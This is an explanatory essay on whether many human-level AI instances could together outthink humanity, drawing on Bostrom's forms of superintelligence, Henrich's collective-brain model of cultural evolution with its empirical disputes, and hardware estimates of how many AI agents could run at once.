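# Collective superintelligence and humanity's cultural advantage

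## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Collective superintelligence is the idea that a great many minds, none remarkable alone, could together far outperform any thinking system that exists today. Artificial intelligence makes the idea concrete, because a computer can run as many copies of an AI system as its hardware allows. Could many such copies, none smarter than a person, together outthink humanity?

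Human history is the main reason to take collective superintelligence seriously. People owe most of their technology to a "collective brain", a population that produces and keeps innovations through social learning, and very little to what any one person could invent. But an AI system might also outdo people by being faster or cleverer, so an argument about the advantage of numbers has to consider speed and quality separately.

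### Basic terms

Most leading AI systems are built around language models. A *model* is a very large mathematical function, and its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the function computes. Training adjusts the weights, and developers usually leave them unchanged afterward. The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

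An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own working context. Instances of the same model share the same weights and differ only in what their contexts contain. An *agent* is an instance that someone has set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A *team* is a set of agents working on a common task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes frozen weights and fixed context windows as features of the current approach that researchers are trying to overcome. These features are a drawback for a team because whatever one instance finds out stays in its own context until something carries it to the others.

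### Bostrom's three forms

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains, which excludes even the strongest chess program. He distinguishes three forms: speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Physical events would still happen at their normal speed, so it would do best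 at work it could do entirely on a computer.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Here Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre turns up for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. (A real planet of that size would implode, as he admits in a note.)

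A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind, thinks vastly better, and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Since no example exists, Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, orderly societies, yet none of them can reason abstractly to any great extent. He attributes the difference to specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans in intelligence roughly as humans surpass elephants or chimpanzees.

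Collective superintelligence is the least clearly defined of the three forms, partly because its threshold depends on the period used as a baseline. Bostrom uses the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and he thinks this growth alone brings present-day humanity close to superintelligence by the standards of the last ice age. The present-day threshold is high enough that neither a 50% larger population nor a better format for academic conferences would reach it.

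A group could become a collective superintelligence by adding members or by organising them better. Cleverer or faster members would help too, but Bostrom counts those gains mainly under quality and speed superintelligence. MegaEarth only adds members, since its institutions are exactly ours. Spoken language, and perhaps writing and printing, improved how people organise, and Bostrom suggests that another invention with as large an effect would produce a collective superintelligence without any increase in population.

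MegaEarth is *loosely integrated*, meaning that its people think separately and exchange results through journals, markets and conversation. Bostrom expects a collective to become more *tightly integrated* as its communication and coordination improve. He thinks it may eventually become a single large mind, which could count as a quality superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar range for AI, from loosely integrated economies of specialised agents that coordinate through prices and auctions to tightly integrated copies of one base agent that share information at very high bandwidth under central direction.

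### Direct and indirect reach

Any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two. For example, a fast mind or a large enough research community could design a cleverer mind. Bostrom therefore says the three forms have the same *indirect reach*. Humanity has it too if people can eventually build any form of superintelligence, though they would take longer.

*Direct reach* is what a system can do without first building something better, and he doubts that the three forms have any definite ordering by this measure. Speed suits long series of steps that must be done in order. Numbers suit tasks that split into parallel parts or call for many perspectives and skills. Quality would be the most capable "in some vague sense", because some problems may have so many interdependent parts that nobody can solve or check them piecemeal. His literary example is *In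 Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone in a cork-lined bedroom and which an office building full of hacks probably could not have equaled.

Whether many ordinary AIs could outthink humanity is an interesting question only for direct reach, meaning what the AIs can do themselves. The question is too easy if it includes indirect reach, because any group that can do AI research might eventually outthink humanity by building a system more intelligent than itself.

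### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

A mind running at a thousand times normal speed and a thousand minds running at normal speed do the same number of hours of thinking per day. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compared the two in *Superintelligence 5* (2014) and concluded that a speed system can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. The collective needs a task that it can split into parallel parts, and it generally loses more to communication between those parts. Each of its members is also slower than the speed system, so the whole collective is held up when only one member can work on a step.

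Grace's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one, depending on how much their individual times vary. If every search takes exactly ten minutes, ten searchers still need ten minutes. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, however long the search has gone on, the first of ten independent searchers finishes in a tenth of the time on average. In that case the group matches the fast individual but doesn't beat them, which fits Grace's claim.

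She considers one exception, which is that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and so think more productively than one person could. She replies that the benefit of diversity is not unique to collectives, because a single fast system could take varied approaches at different times.

It seems right in principle that a sufficiently fast mind can do the work of every member of the committee in turn, but it has to remember all their roles. A person at a thousand times normal speed would still need to learn and remember a thousand specialities. A language model would need to fit them into one context window, or else save one context and load the next, which would make it hard to tell from a collective whose members take turns. Grace also compares the forms at equal scale and leaves their price aside. With language models, running many instances tends to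 be cheaper than running one very fast one, since each token depends on the one before it. Extra chips soon stop making one instance much faster, but they can always run more instances.

### Throughput and reach

Two measures help describe systems that do not fit neatly into one form. *Throughput* is how many problems a system solves in a given time, and *reach* is how hard a problem it can solve at all.

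Suppose 1,000 copies of a human-level model each run 50 times faster than a person. On problems they can tackle separately, they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 person-years of work in a calendar year. On a single chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, the other 999 copies don't help, so the work goes only 50 times faster than a person's. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup for work that can only partly be divided. The copies are therefore a collective of fairly fast minds, although a factor of 50 falls short of what Bostrom would call a speed superintelligence.

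Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that comes to 200,000 person-years of work in a single year, four times what the thousand copies can do at most. The copies have an advantage in depth, since each does 50 years of consecutive work in that year and each expert had only ten. On paper, 4,000 copies of an expert-level model would match the experts' total. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level instances, each orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence.

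These calculations assume that twice as many workers do twice as much work, but the history of science gives some reason to doubt that. PhilGoetz, a commenter in Grace's reading group, used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances flat. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that the scientific community cannot take in most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said that each publishable experiment had to be far harder than the last, and doubted that a scientific community as small as that of the 1700s could keep up today's pace. The counts were informal and fit either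 explanation. Under both, MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins would produce much less than 700,000 times the work of one Einstein.

Extra throughput brings new problems within reach only under certain conditions. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. Then at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts bring the chance to about 63 percent, so a problem that was practically unsolvable may now be solved. This works only if the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise the right answer. If *p* is zero because the problem needs a concept that no member can form, more attempts don't help. Extra work also adds little to blind search. A puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices and no shortcut has 2^*n* possible answers, so multiplying the work by 50,000 extends the largest solvable *n* by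 fewer than 16. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about a large class of hard computing problems, where progress usually comes from good heuristics and approximations rather than more computation.

Companies illustrate both measures. In Bostrom's examples, a hamburger franchise gains throughput by opening restaurants, but the thousandth restaurant can't solve any problem that the first could not. Building a space shuttle takes different engineers working on different components, and none of them could build it alone. Companies are also slow, as Grace noticed. If somebody steals chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target, an employee can respond as fast as any individual would. Target's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which perhaps took months or years to develop. A company is not a collective superintelligence, because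 it does not vastly outperform every other organisation in almost every field.

A single model that argues with itself is harder to classify. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with close relatives not trained to do this. Across 8,262 problems, the reasoning models far more often asked and answered their own questions, switched perspective and reconciled opposing views, even after adjusting for the greater length of their reasoning. Another language model labelled these behaviours, so this part of the evidence depends on how that model separated one "voice" from the next.

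Kim and colleagues then intervened directly in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with conversational surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model played an arithmetic game raised its accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more, so some of the gain may come from extra checking rather than from debate itself. The experiment covered only one game and one small model.

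Still, the result bears on Grace's reply about diversity, because one system takes up varied approaches at different times and seems to do better for it. The system is a single instance with one context, producing one token after another. Its internal debate takes time but extends its reach by making it more accurate on problems it would otherwise get wrong. Bostrom expected very tight integration to turn a collective into a better single mind, and this kind of model looks like a small example of that.

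Actual systems can combine these forms. A company may use a team of agents, each of which runs faster than a person and debates with itself before acting. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats internal debate, joint work by people and AI, and growing populations of agents as parts of one development. When such a system does well, working out how much of its success comes from the number of agents takes some care.

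### What "no single instance exceeds human ability" requires

The premise that no single instance exceeds human ability holds quality fixed. If a group of human-level members still outperforms humanity, the advantage must come from their number, speed or organisation.

The thousand copies above satisfy the premise even though they run at 50 times human speed, so a test of the collective form alone would also have to hold speed fixed, or at least account for it separately. The premise also does not specify which human sets the standard. Genewein and colleagues use "human-level" to mean the level of the median person, and a thousand copies of a median adult are a very different workforce from a thousand copies of a leading chemist.

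The premise is most useful if it means that, given the same working time, no instance can solve problems that a capable human could not. It can't sensibly mean that an instance is at or below human level in every respect, because that would exclude any model that can take in several books in seconds, as current ones can. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman on many of them already, because AI abilities are so uneven. In parts of mathematics, even the narrower reading may be out of date. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time.

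## How human groups achieve what no individual could

In Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, making a bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, four kinds of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of which had no other use. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) gives the arrow as an example of a skill that is hard to learn, because small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affect how well the arrow works. Inventing the whole procedure alone would be far harder. The foragers who made these arrows had no better brains than anyone else, but they learned the procedure from other people, who had learned it from others before them.

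### The collective brain

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations until they exceed what one individual could invent. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare the group that produces it to a brain and its members to neurons. They argue that an invention does not depend on any particular genius, just as a thought does not depend on any particular neuron.

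A learner picks somebody who is good at a task and copies them. The copy is usually worse, because the learner sees only what the expert does and has to guess the rest. Occasionally a copy is better, through a lucky mistake, an experiment or an insight. The next learners copy whoever has the better version, so the improvement outlives the person who made it. A technique can improve this way without anyone understanding why it works, and after enough rounds no living person could reinvent it from scratch.

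Muthukrishna and Henrich trace new ideas to luck, recombining existing ideas and making small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally let some touch a hot stove. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace separately arrived at the idea of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. At least 22 people had built incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs.

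The opposing view is that inventions come from individual effort. Muthukrishna and Henrich quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who credits inventions to moments when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Their own examples are partly consistent with this view. Goodyear recognised what the stove had done to the rubber because he already knew the industry's problems, and many other people must have burned rubber without learning anything. They also concede that nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations, so a list of famous accidents can't establish how often luck matters.

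### Sociality, fidelity and variance

Muthukrishna and Henrich name three factors that determine how fast a collective brain innovates. Two of them are *sociality*, the number of people a learner can learn from, and *transmission fidelity*, how closely a copy matches the original. Sociality depends on the population's size and how well its members are connected. Patient teachers, a long childhood, language, writing and simplifying the technique all raise fidelity.

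*Transmission variance* is how much learners differ in what they take away from the same demonstration. It can help a group improve a technique, even though most deviations make the technique worse, because learners choose whom to copy. Bad versions mostly disappear with the people who hold them, while a rare good version spreads. Across 68 countries, those whose people differed more in values and beliefs tended to be more innovative. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because innovative countries tolerate more disagreement.

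The three factors affect one another. If a task is so easy that everybody copies it perfectly, more teachers add nothing. Very dense contact can reduce variance because everyone ends up copying the same few people, although Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from this point.

### Henrich's model

Henrich's 2004 model turns this account into an equation. Each person has a number, *z*, for their skill at some task, such as making nets. In every generation, *N* learners all copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Their most common result falls short of that person's skill by α, and β measures how widely their results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. He also tried a more symmetrical curve and reached the same qualitative conclusions.

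The change in average skill from one generation to the next is a gain minus a loss:

- The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- The loss comes from imperfect copying. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its most common value, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert.

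Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves when a group has more than *N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577) learners. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. For a skill with a ratio of 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners.

With 1,000 learners, average skill at this task rises by nearly half of β in each generation. With 300, it falls by about 0.72β. Talented people still appear in the smaller group and may reinvent what their ancestors knew, but the next generation copies them too poorly to preserve it. Henrich expects the decline to continue until people settle on a simpler technique that a group of their size can sustain.

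Because *N* appears inside a logarithm, extra people help less and less. A million learners could sustain a skill with a ratio of about 14.4, which is only twice as hard, by this measure, as what 616 can sustain. Better copying is much more powerful. Halving α brings the ratio down from 7 to 3.5 and the threshold from 616 learners to about 19. (If copies were exact, with α and β both zero, skill would neither fall nor rise.)

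The assumption that everybody copies the best person is plainly unrealistic. Henrich therefore considers a version in which some learners copy their parents instead, and finds that change is slower but the threshold stays the same. This version assumes that people who copy their parents lose nothing on average, which is generous in a model where copying losses matter so much. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested other assumptions about how people learn and concluded that the model "largely withstands" them. Vaesen was more critical in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), which points out that the effect of population size disappears in simulations where people copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. Several field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies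 learn mainly from their parents, at least at first, although Henrich doubts the methods of some of these studies.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had roughly 4,000 inhabitants. Henrich leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners per skill.

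The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Tasmania's archaeological record also suggests a decline. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago, and bone tools then vanished. Stone tools improved a little over the same period.

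The model can produce this mixture of loss and improvement. If isolation cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, as in one of Henrich's illustrations, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from gaining 0.87β per generation to losing 0.52β. A skill with a ratio of 5 would keep improving, but more slowly.

Other researchers had suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and has a similar windy, maritime climate. Foragers there kept bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with peoples to the north. He also considers random loss, in which a small group forgets a skill because the few people who know it happen not to pass it on. But random loss should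 affect simple skills too, and people should eventually reinvent the useful ones.

The main dispute is over what the Tasmanians lost. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These could easily be made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long afterwards, Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined and traded ochre, built waterproof shelters and made bark canoes, all of which look harder. If so, they kept skills more difficult than the one they lost. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call "seaworthy" and Henrich describes as crude rafts. Fish bones also vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago, but some archaeologists think the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished.

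Henrich answers that the contrast with the mainland needs explaining whether a technique was lost or never developed. That seems fair, but he then gives up his most distinctive claim, that a population can lose skills it once had. Tasmania is also a single case in which isolation, climate and population all changed at about the same time, so although it illustrates the model well, it is weak evidence for it.

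### Toolkits on Pacific islands

Islands are useful for testing the idea more widely, because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups at the time of first contact with the West. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited bamboo crab trap has 16 (Ridley, *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*).

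Stan's *loo datasets*, a set of examples for statistical software, include figures on the tools of Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool averaging 6.6 parts each, while Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds averaging 3.2. Contact with other islands seemed to matter as well as population. Yap, with 4,791 people and frequent contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while the more isolated Santa Cruz group, with 3,600 people, had 24.

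Across all ten groups, the number of tools correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of population. Without Hawaii, the correlation falls to 0.68. There are exceptions, such as a well-connected group of 8,000 people with only 19 kinds of tool. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences between islands.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 40 small-scale societies that farmed or herded. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of tool parts. Population size was the only significant factor even when the analysis included the risk of food shortages.

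These results fit Henrich's model, but they also fit other models. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* points out that a large group has more potential inventors and more people who know how to make each tool. Vaesen and colleagues add that large societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques than somebody who has to do everything, even though fewer people then learn smithing. Neither Kline and Boyd nor another supportive study, of 45 food-producing societies, accounted for specialisation.

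### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can vary the size of a group while holding the task constant. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues recruited 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, and put them in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then tried to maintain or improve the designs. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve in larger groups. Larger groups were also more likely to retain both kinds of tool.

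Even this result is disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex and Mesoudi still count the experiment as support, but Derex ran it, so their review does little to settle the dispute.

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) used a different design, in which each laboratory "generation" learned from the one before. Participants had to recreate a picture with image-editing software after learning from either one or five members of the previous generation. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily only among those who could learn from five people. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots. Skill fell faster, and to a lower level, among learners who had only one person to learn from.

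These participants mostly learned from the most successful model but also borrowed from the next best. In Henrich's equation each learner copies only one person, so the experiment is better evidence for the general idea of a collective brain than for the equation. Derex and Mesoudi say the same of most experiments in this field. They count five experiments, by four research teams, that found a benefit from larger groups.

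One well-known experiment found that having more people to learn from can hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only when they saw one, and it improved no more than among people working alone. Those who saw two or four had access to better planes, but the extra information may have overloaded their working memory. Derex and Mesoudi object that the experimenters made participants watch each earlier participant for a minute and a half, in random order, instead of letting them choose the best one.

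That objection is convincing, because the theory depends heavily on selection. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning* tested selection directly with 3,450 participants in 20 populations over 12 generations. Participants had to sort a hidden sequence of numbers, and a few discovered efficient methods. These methods survived in populations where learners could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they often died out, and people converged on worse methods that were easier to pass on. So a larger group benefits its members only if they can find out who is worth copying.

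### The evidence from hunter-gatherers

The most serious challenge to the model comes from foraging societies like those it was meant to explain. Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two of the eight they found supported population size as a cause: Kline and Boyd's study of the Pacific islands and the study of 45 food-producing societies. Four of the other six found that toolkit complexity was related only to environmental risk.

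The *risk hypothesis* is that people make elaborate, specialised tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. It explains cases that fit poorly with Henrich's model, such as the Inuit groups in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, which had only a few hundred members but some of the most intricate tools of any foragers. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) concludes that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools support the risk hypothesis. It also objects that Henrich's model works only if the best individuals have implausibly high skill.

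Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to Vaesen and colleagues in the same journal. Derex and Mesoudi, who both signed the reply, later reviewed the defenders' main arguments. The model depends on the number of people who share information, which may be much larger than the number in one band. A few hundred Inuit in regular contact with their neighbours belong to a bigger collective brain, and studies that treat each band as isolated underestimate its size. Several of the negative studies also reuse the same data, so they are not independent tests.

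The point about contact is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test. Archaeologists can rarely measure how much distant groups learned from one another, and a defender can always suppose that a small group with complex tools had more contact than anyone recorded. Kline and Boyd's study is valuable mainly because it estimated contact separately. For now, population size predicts toolkits fairly well among food producers and poorly among hunter-gatherers. Both explanations could be right, since risk affects which tools are worth having and population affects which a group can keep.

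### Better brains or bigger groups

Henrich told a reporter in 2013, in a story carried by History News Network, that "for producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart." Comparisons with other apes give this some support. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) notes that trained chimpanzees often beat people at remembering digits that flash briefly on a screen, and that they find the best strategy in some simple games faster. Muthukrishna and Henrich also mention the many explorers who, despite having capable human brains, failed to survive in new environments because they lacked local knowledge.

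Bostrom puts more weight on the individual brain. In *Superintelligence*, he notes that even members of small hunter-gatherer bands isolated from large societies far surpass other animals intellectually. He infers that better cognitive architecture explains much of the human lead.

More people have contributed to a band's knowledge than its present size suggests. Its members inherit language, fire and techniques from thousands of years of ancestors, some of whom lived in larger or better-connected populations. Small groups can also keep a good deal of culture under Henrich's equation, in which fifty learners can sustain any skill with a ratio below about 4.5. So isolated bands do not reliably show what human brains can do without a collective.

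Bostrom is still right that the brain has to come first in some sense, because chimpanzees also live in groups but have accumulated very little culture. Individual ability enters Henrich's equation through α, the loss in copying. Suppose a skill has a ratio of 7 for humans and 20 for an ape that is worse at copying. Humans would need 616 learners to sustain the skill, while the ape would need about 270 million, which is more than any realistic population could provide.

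The main proponents of the collective brain accept much of this. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains, group size and learning evolve together. Cumulative culture rarely took off unless copying was at least about 85 percent accurate in populations that already relied on social learning, or close to 100 percent accurate in those that did not, although the simulation was deliberately designed to be hard for social learners. Muthukrishna and Henrich's conditions for a takeoff also include ancestors who were good at learning on their own, since somebody has to discover things worth copying. On this account, larger brains made more culture possible and the food that culture provided helped support larger brains, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the human lead each one explains.

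People have spread from Africa to nearly every environment on Earth over the last 60,000 years, mostly through new technology and customs, with comparatively little genetic adaptation. Accumulated culture, much more than better brains, explains the difference between a Stone Age toolkit and a modern economy. Population grew as culture accumulated, but farming, specialisation and writing also spread in the same period, and discoveries had more time to build up. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, give political, legal and scientific institutions some of the credit for turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

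Group size and connection therefore explain part of human success, though they probably explain how people keep complex skills better than how people first developed them. They matter most when members copy accurately and can tell which neighbours to copy. Modern cities seem to benefit from both, since larger cities produce more patents per person, although inventive people may also be more likely to move to them.

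## The argument from human culture to a population of AI instances

Henrich's equation doesn't require the learners to be human. If AI instances can learn from one another, a large enough population of them might build up knowledge as humanity has, possibly on a larger scale and in much less time.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. *The culture premise.* Humanity's lead over other animals came largely from thinking that many people pooled and accumulated.
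2. *The scaling premise.* The power of this process grows with the number of minds, the connections between them, the fidelity with which they pass on what they know, and the variety of their ideas.
3. *The comparison premise.* AI instances of human-level ability could exceed humanity on enough of these factors.

The conclusion is that AI instances could outdo humanity even if no single one exceeded human ability.

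Bostrom's view that better brains explain much of the human lead counts against the culture premise. It weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the argument already assumes that each instance has human-level ability. If human success required both good brains and large groups, the instances already have the equivalent of the brains and lack only the group.

A related but more serious worry is that models, which learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit an "abstraction barrier". A model with this limit could match people on nearly every existing test and still lack the ability that got human culture started. This would count against the comparison premise, since such instances would not really be human-level. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of them might still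 get far beyond human level, but that seems doubtful for any problem that needs a concept no member can form.

Most of the contrary evidence concerns the scaling premise. Population size predicts toolkits poorly among hunter-gatherers, research yields less per scientist than it used to, and groups sometimes think worse than their members. The comparison premise faces objections specific to AI. The supply of chips is limited, an instance with frozen weights does not retain what it learns, copies of one model may think too much alike, and large teams may coordinate badly.

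Two other objections are to the conclusion. The first is that some work has to wait for slow experiments or earlier steps, however many minds are available. But slow experiments hold people up as well, so these delays limit what an AI population could achieve but don't show that people would stay ahead of it. The second is that people will use AI too. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target, which is why their standard fixes human technology at its 2010 level.

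It is also difficult to say what counts as "enough" in the comparison premise, because the factors do not simply add up. In Henrich's equation, the effect of the number of learners is multiplied by β, the spread of their results. If a million people learn a skill with a copying ratio of 7, their average skill rises by about 7.4β per generation. If 100 million AI copies lose nothing in copying but vary only a tenth as much as people do, their average skill rises by about 1.9 times the human β, roughly a quarter as much.

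But an AI generation could be much shorter. If the instances finished a round of learning in a month, they would complete 300 rounds in a human generation of 25 years and gain about 570β. This is only an illustration, since β is unknown for AI teams and the instances would have to identify the best result correctly in each round. Still, it suggests that the pace of learning could matter more than the number of learners.

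### Copying a trained skill

Every new chemist has to spend years in school. A model's skills are in its weights, so a developer can duplicate everything a trained model has learned by copying a file. The weights of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, take up about 500 gigabytes according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A 10-gigabit connection can transfer that much data in about seven minutes.

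In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) lists advantages of machines, including that each copy starts with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can include an instance's memory as well as its program. An agent that has spent a week learning a large piece of software could become a hundred agents who all know it. After that, their experiences differ, and combining what they learn is a separate problem.

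One set of weights can also serve many instances at once. To produce a token, the hardware must move the weights from memory to the processors, and it can do this once for a whole batch of instances. In Epoch AI's calculation, a rack of 72 chips handling short requests keeps gaining throughput until it serves about 870 users. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the gains end at about 130 users.

The hardware used to train a model can run many instances of it, because training processes a huge amount of text quickly. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The hardware then processes about 2.3 million tokens per second. At the same rate, it could run about 66,000 instances that each write 35 tokens per second. The real number could be higher or lower, since writing a token takes less computation than training on one but uses memory less efficiently.

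Developers also have a lot of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The company split its computing that year about equally between research and serving users, so it could have run roughly twice as many instances if it had used the research half to run them too.

### How many instances could run

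A simple formula gives an upper limit on the number of instances:

instances = *C* / (2 × *P* × *r*)

Here *C* is the computation available per second, *P* is the number of *active parameters* (the weights the model uses for each token), and *r* is the number of tokens each instance produces per second. The factor of 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each active weight takes per token.

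By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its Blackwell chips, which in theory can do 4.2 × 10²² operations per second in total. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and runs at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed that users will accept, each instance needs 7 × 10¹² operations per second. The chips could then run about 6 billion instances, which is not far short of the world's population.

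The true number is much lower. The formula leaves out the work of reading input and looking back over the context, and it assumes that chips always run at full speed. Epoch AI estimated what the same racks could actually produce with Kimi K2.6, after adjusting its calculation to match tests on real hardware. Dividing its totals by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total output, tokens per second | Instances |
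|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Agents read far more than they write. In the coding tasks behind Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a request averages about 27,000 tokens of input and can reach 131,000. A reasonable estimate is therefore 14 million to 170 million agents. In a note to *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the chips could run fewer instances of a leading model. On the other hand, Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

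The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it has recently grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Another year of 4.6-fold growth would turn 14 million to 170 million agents into roughly 65 million to 780 million. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach a similar range using projected shipments of memory chips instead. They find that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper limit of nearly 2 billion with cheaper models.

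These numbers are smaller than the human population but large compared with most professions. The world has about 30 million software engineers, for example. Each instance runs continuously, and 35 tokens per second is around ten times as fast as a person talks. The amount of useful work per token is harder to estimate.

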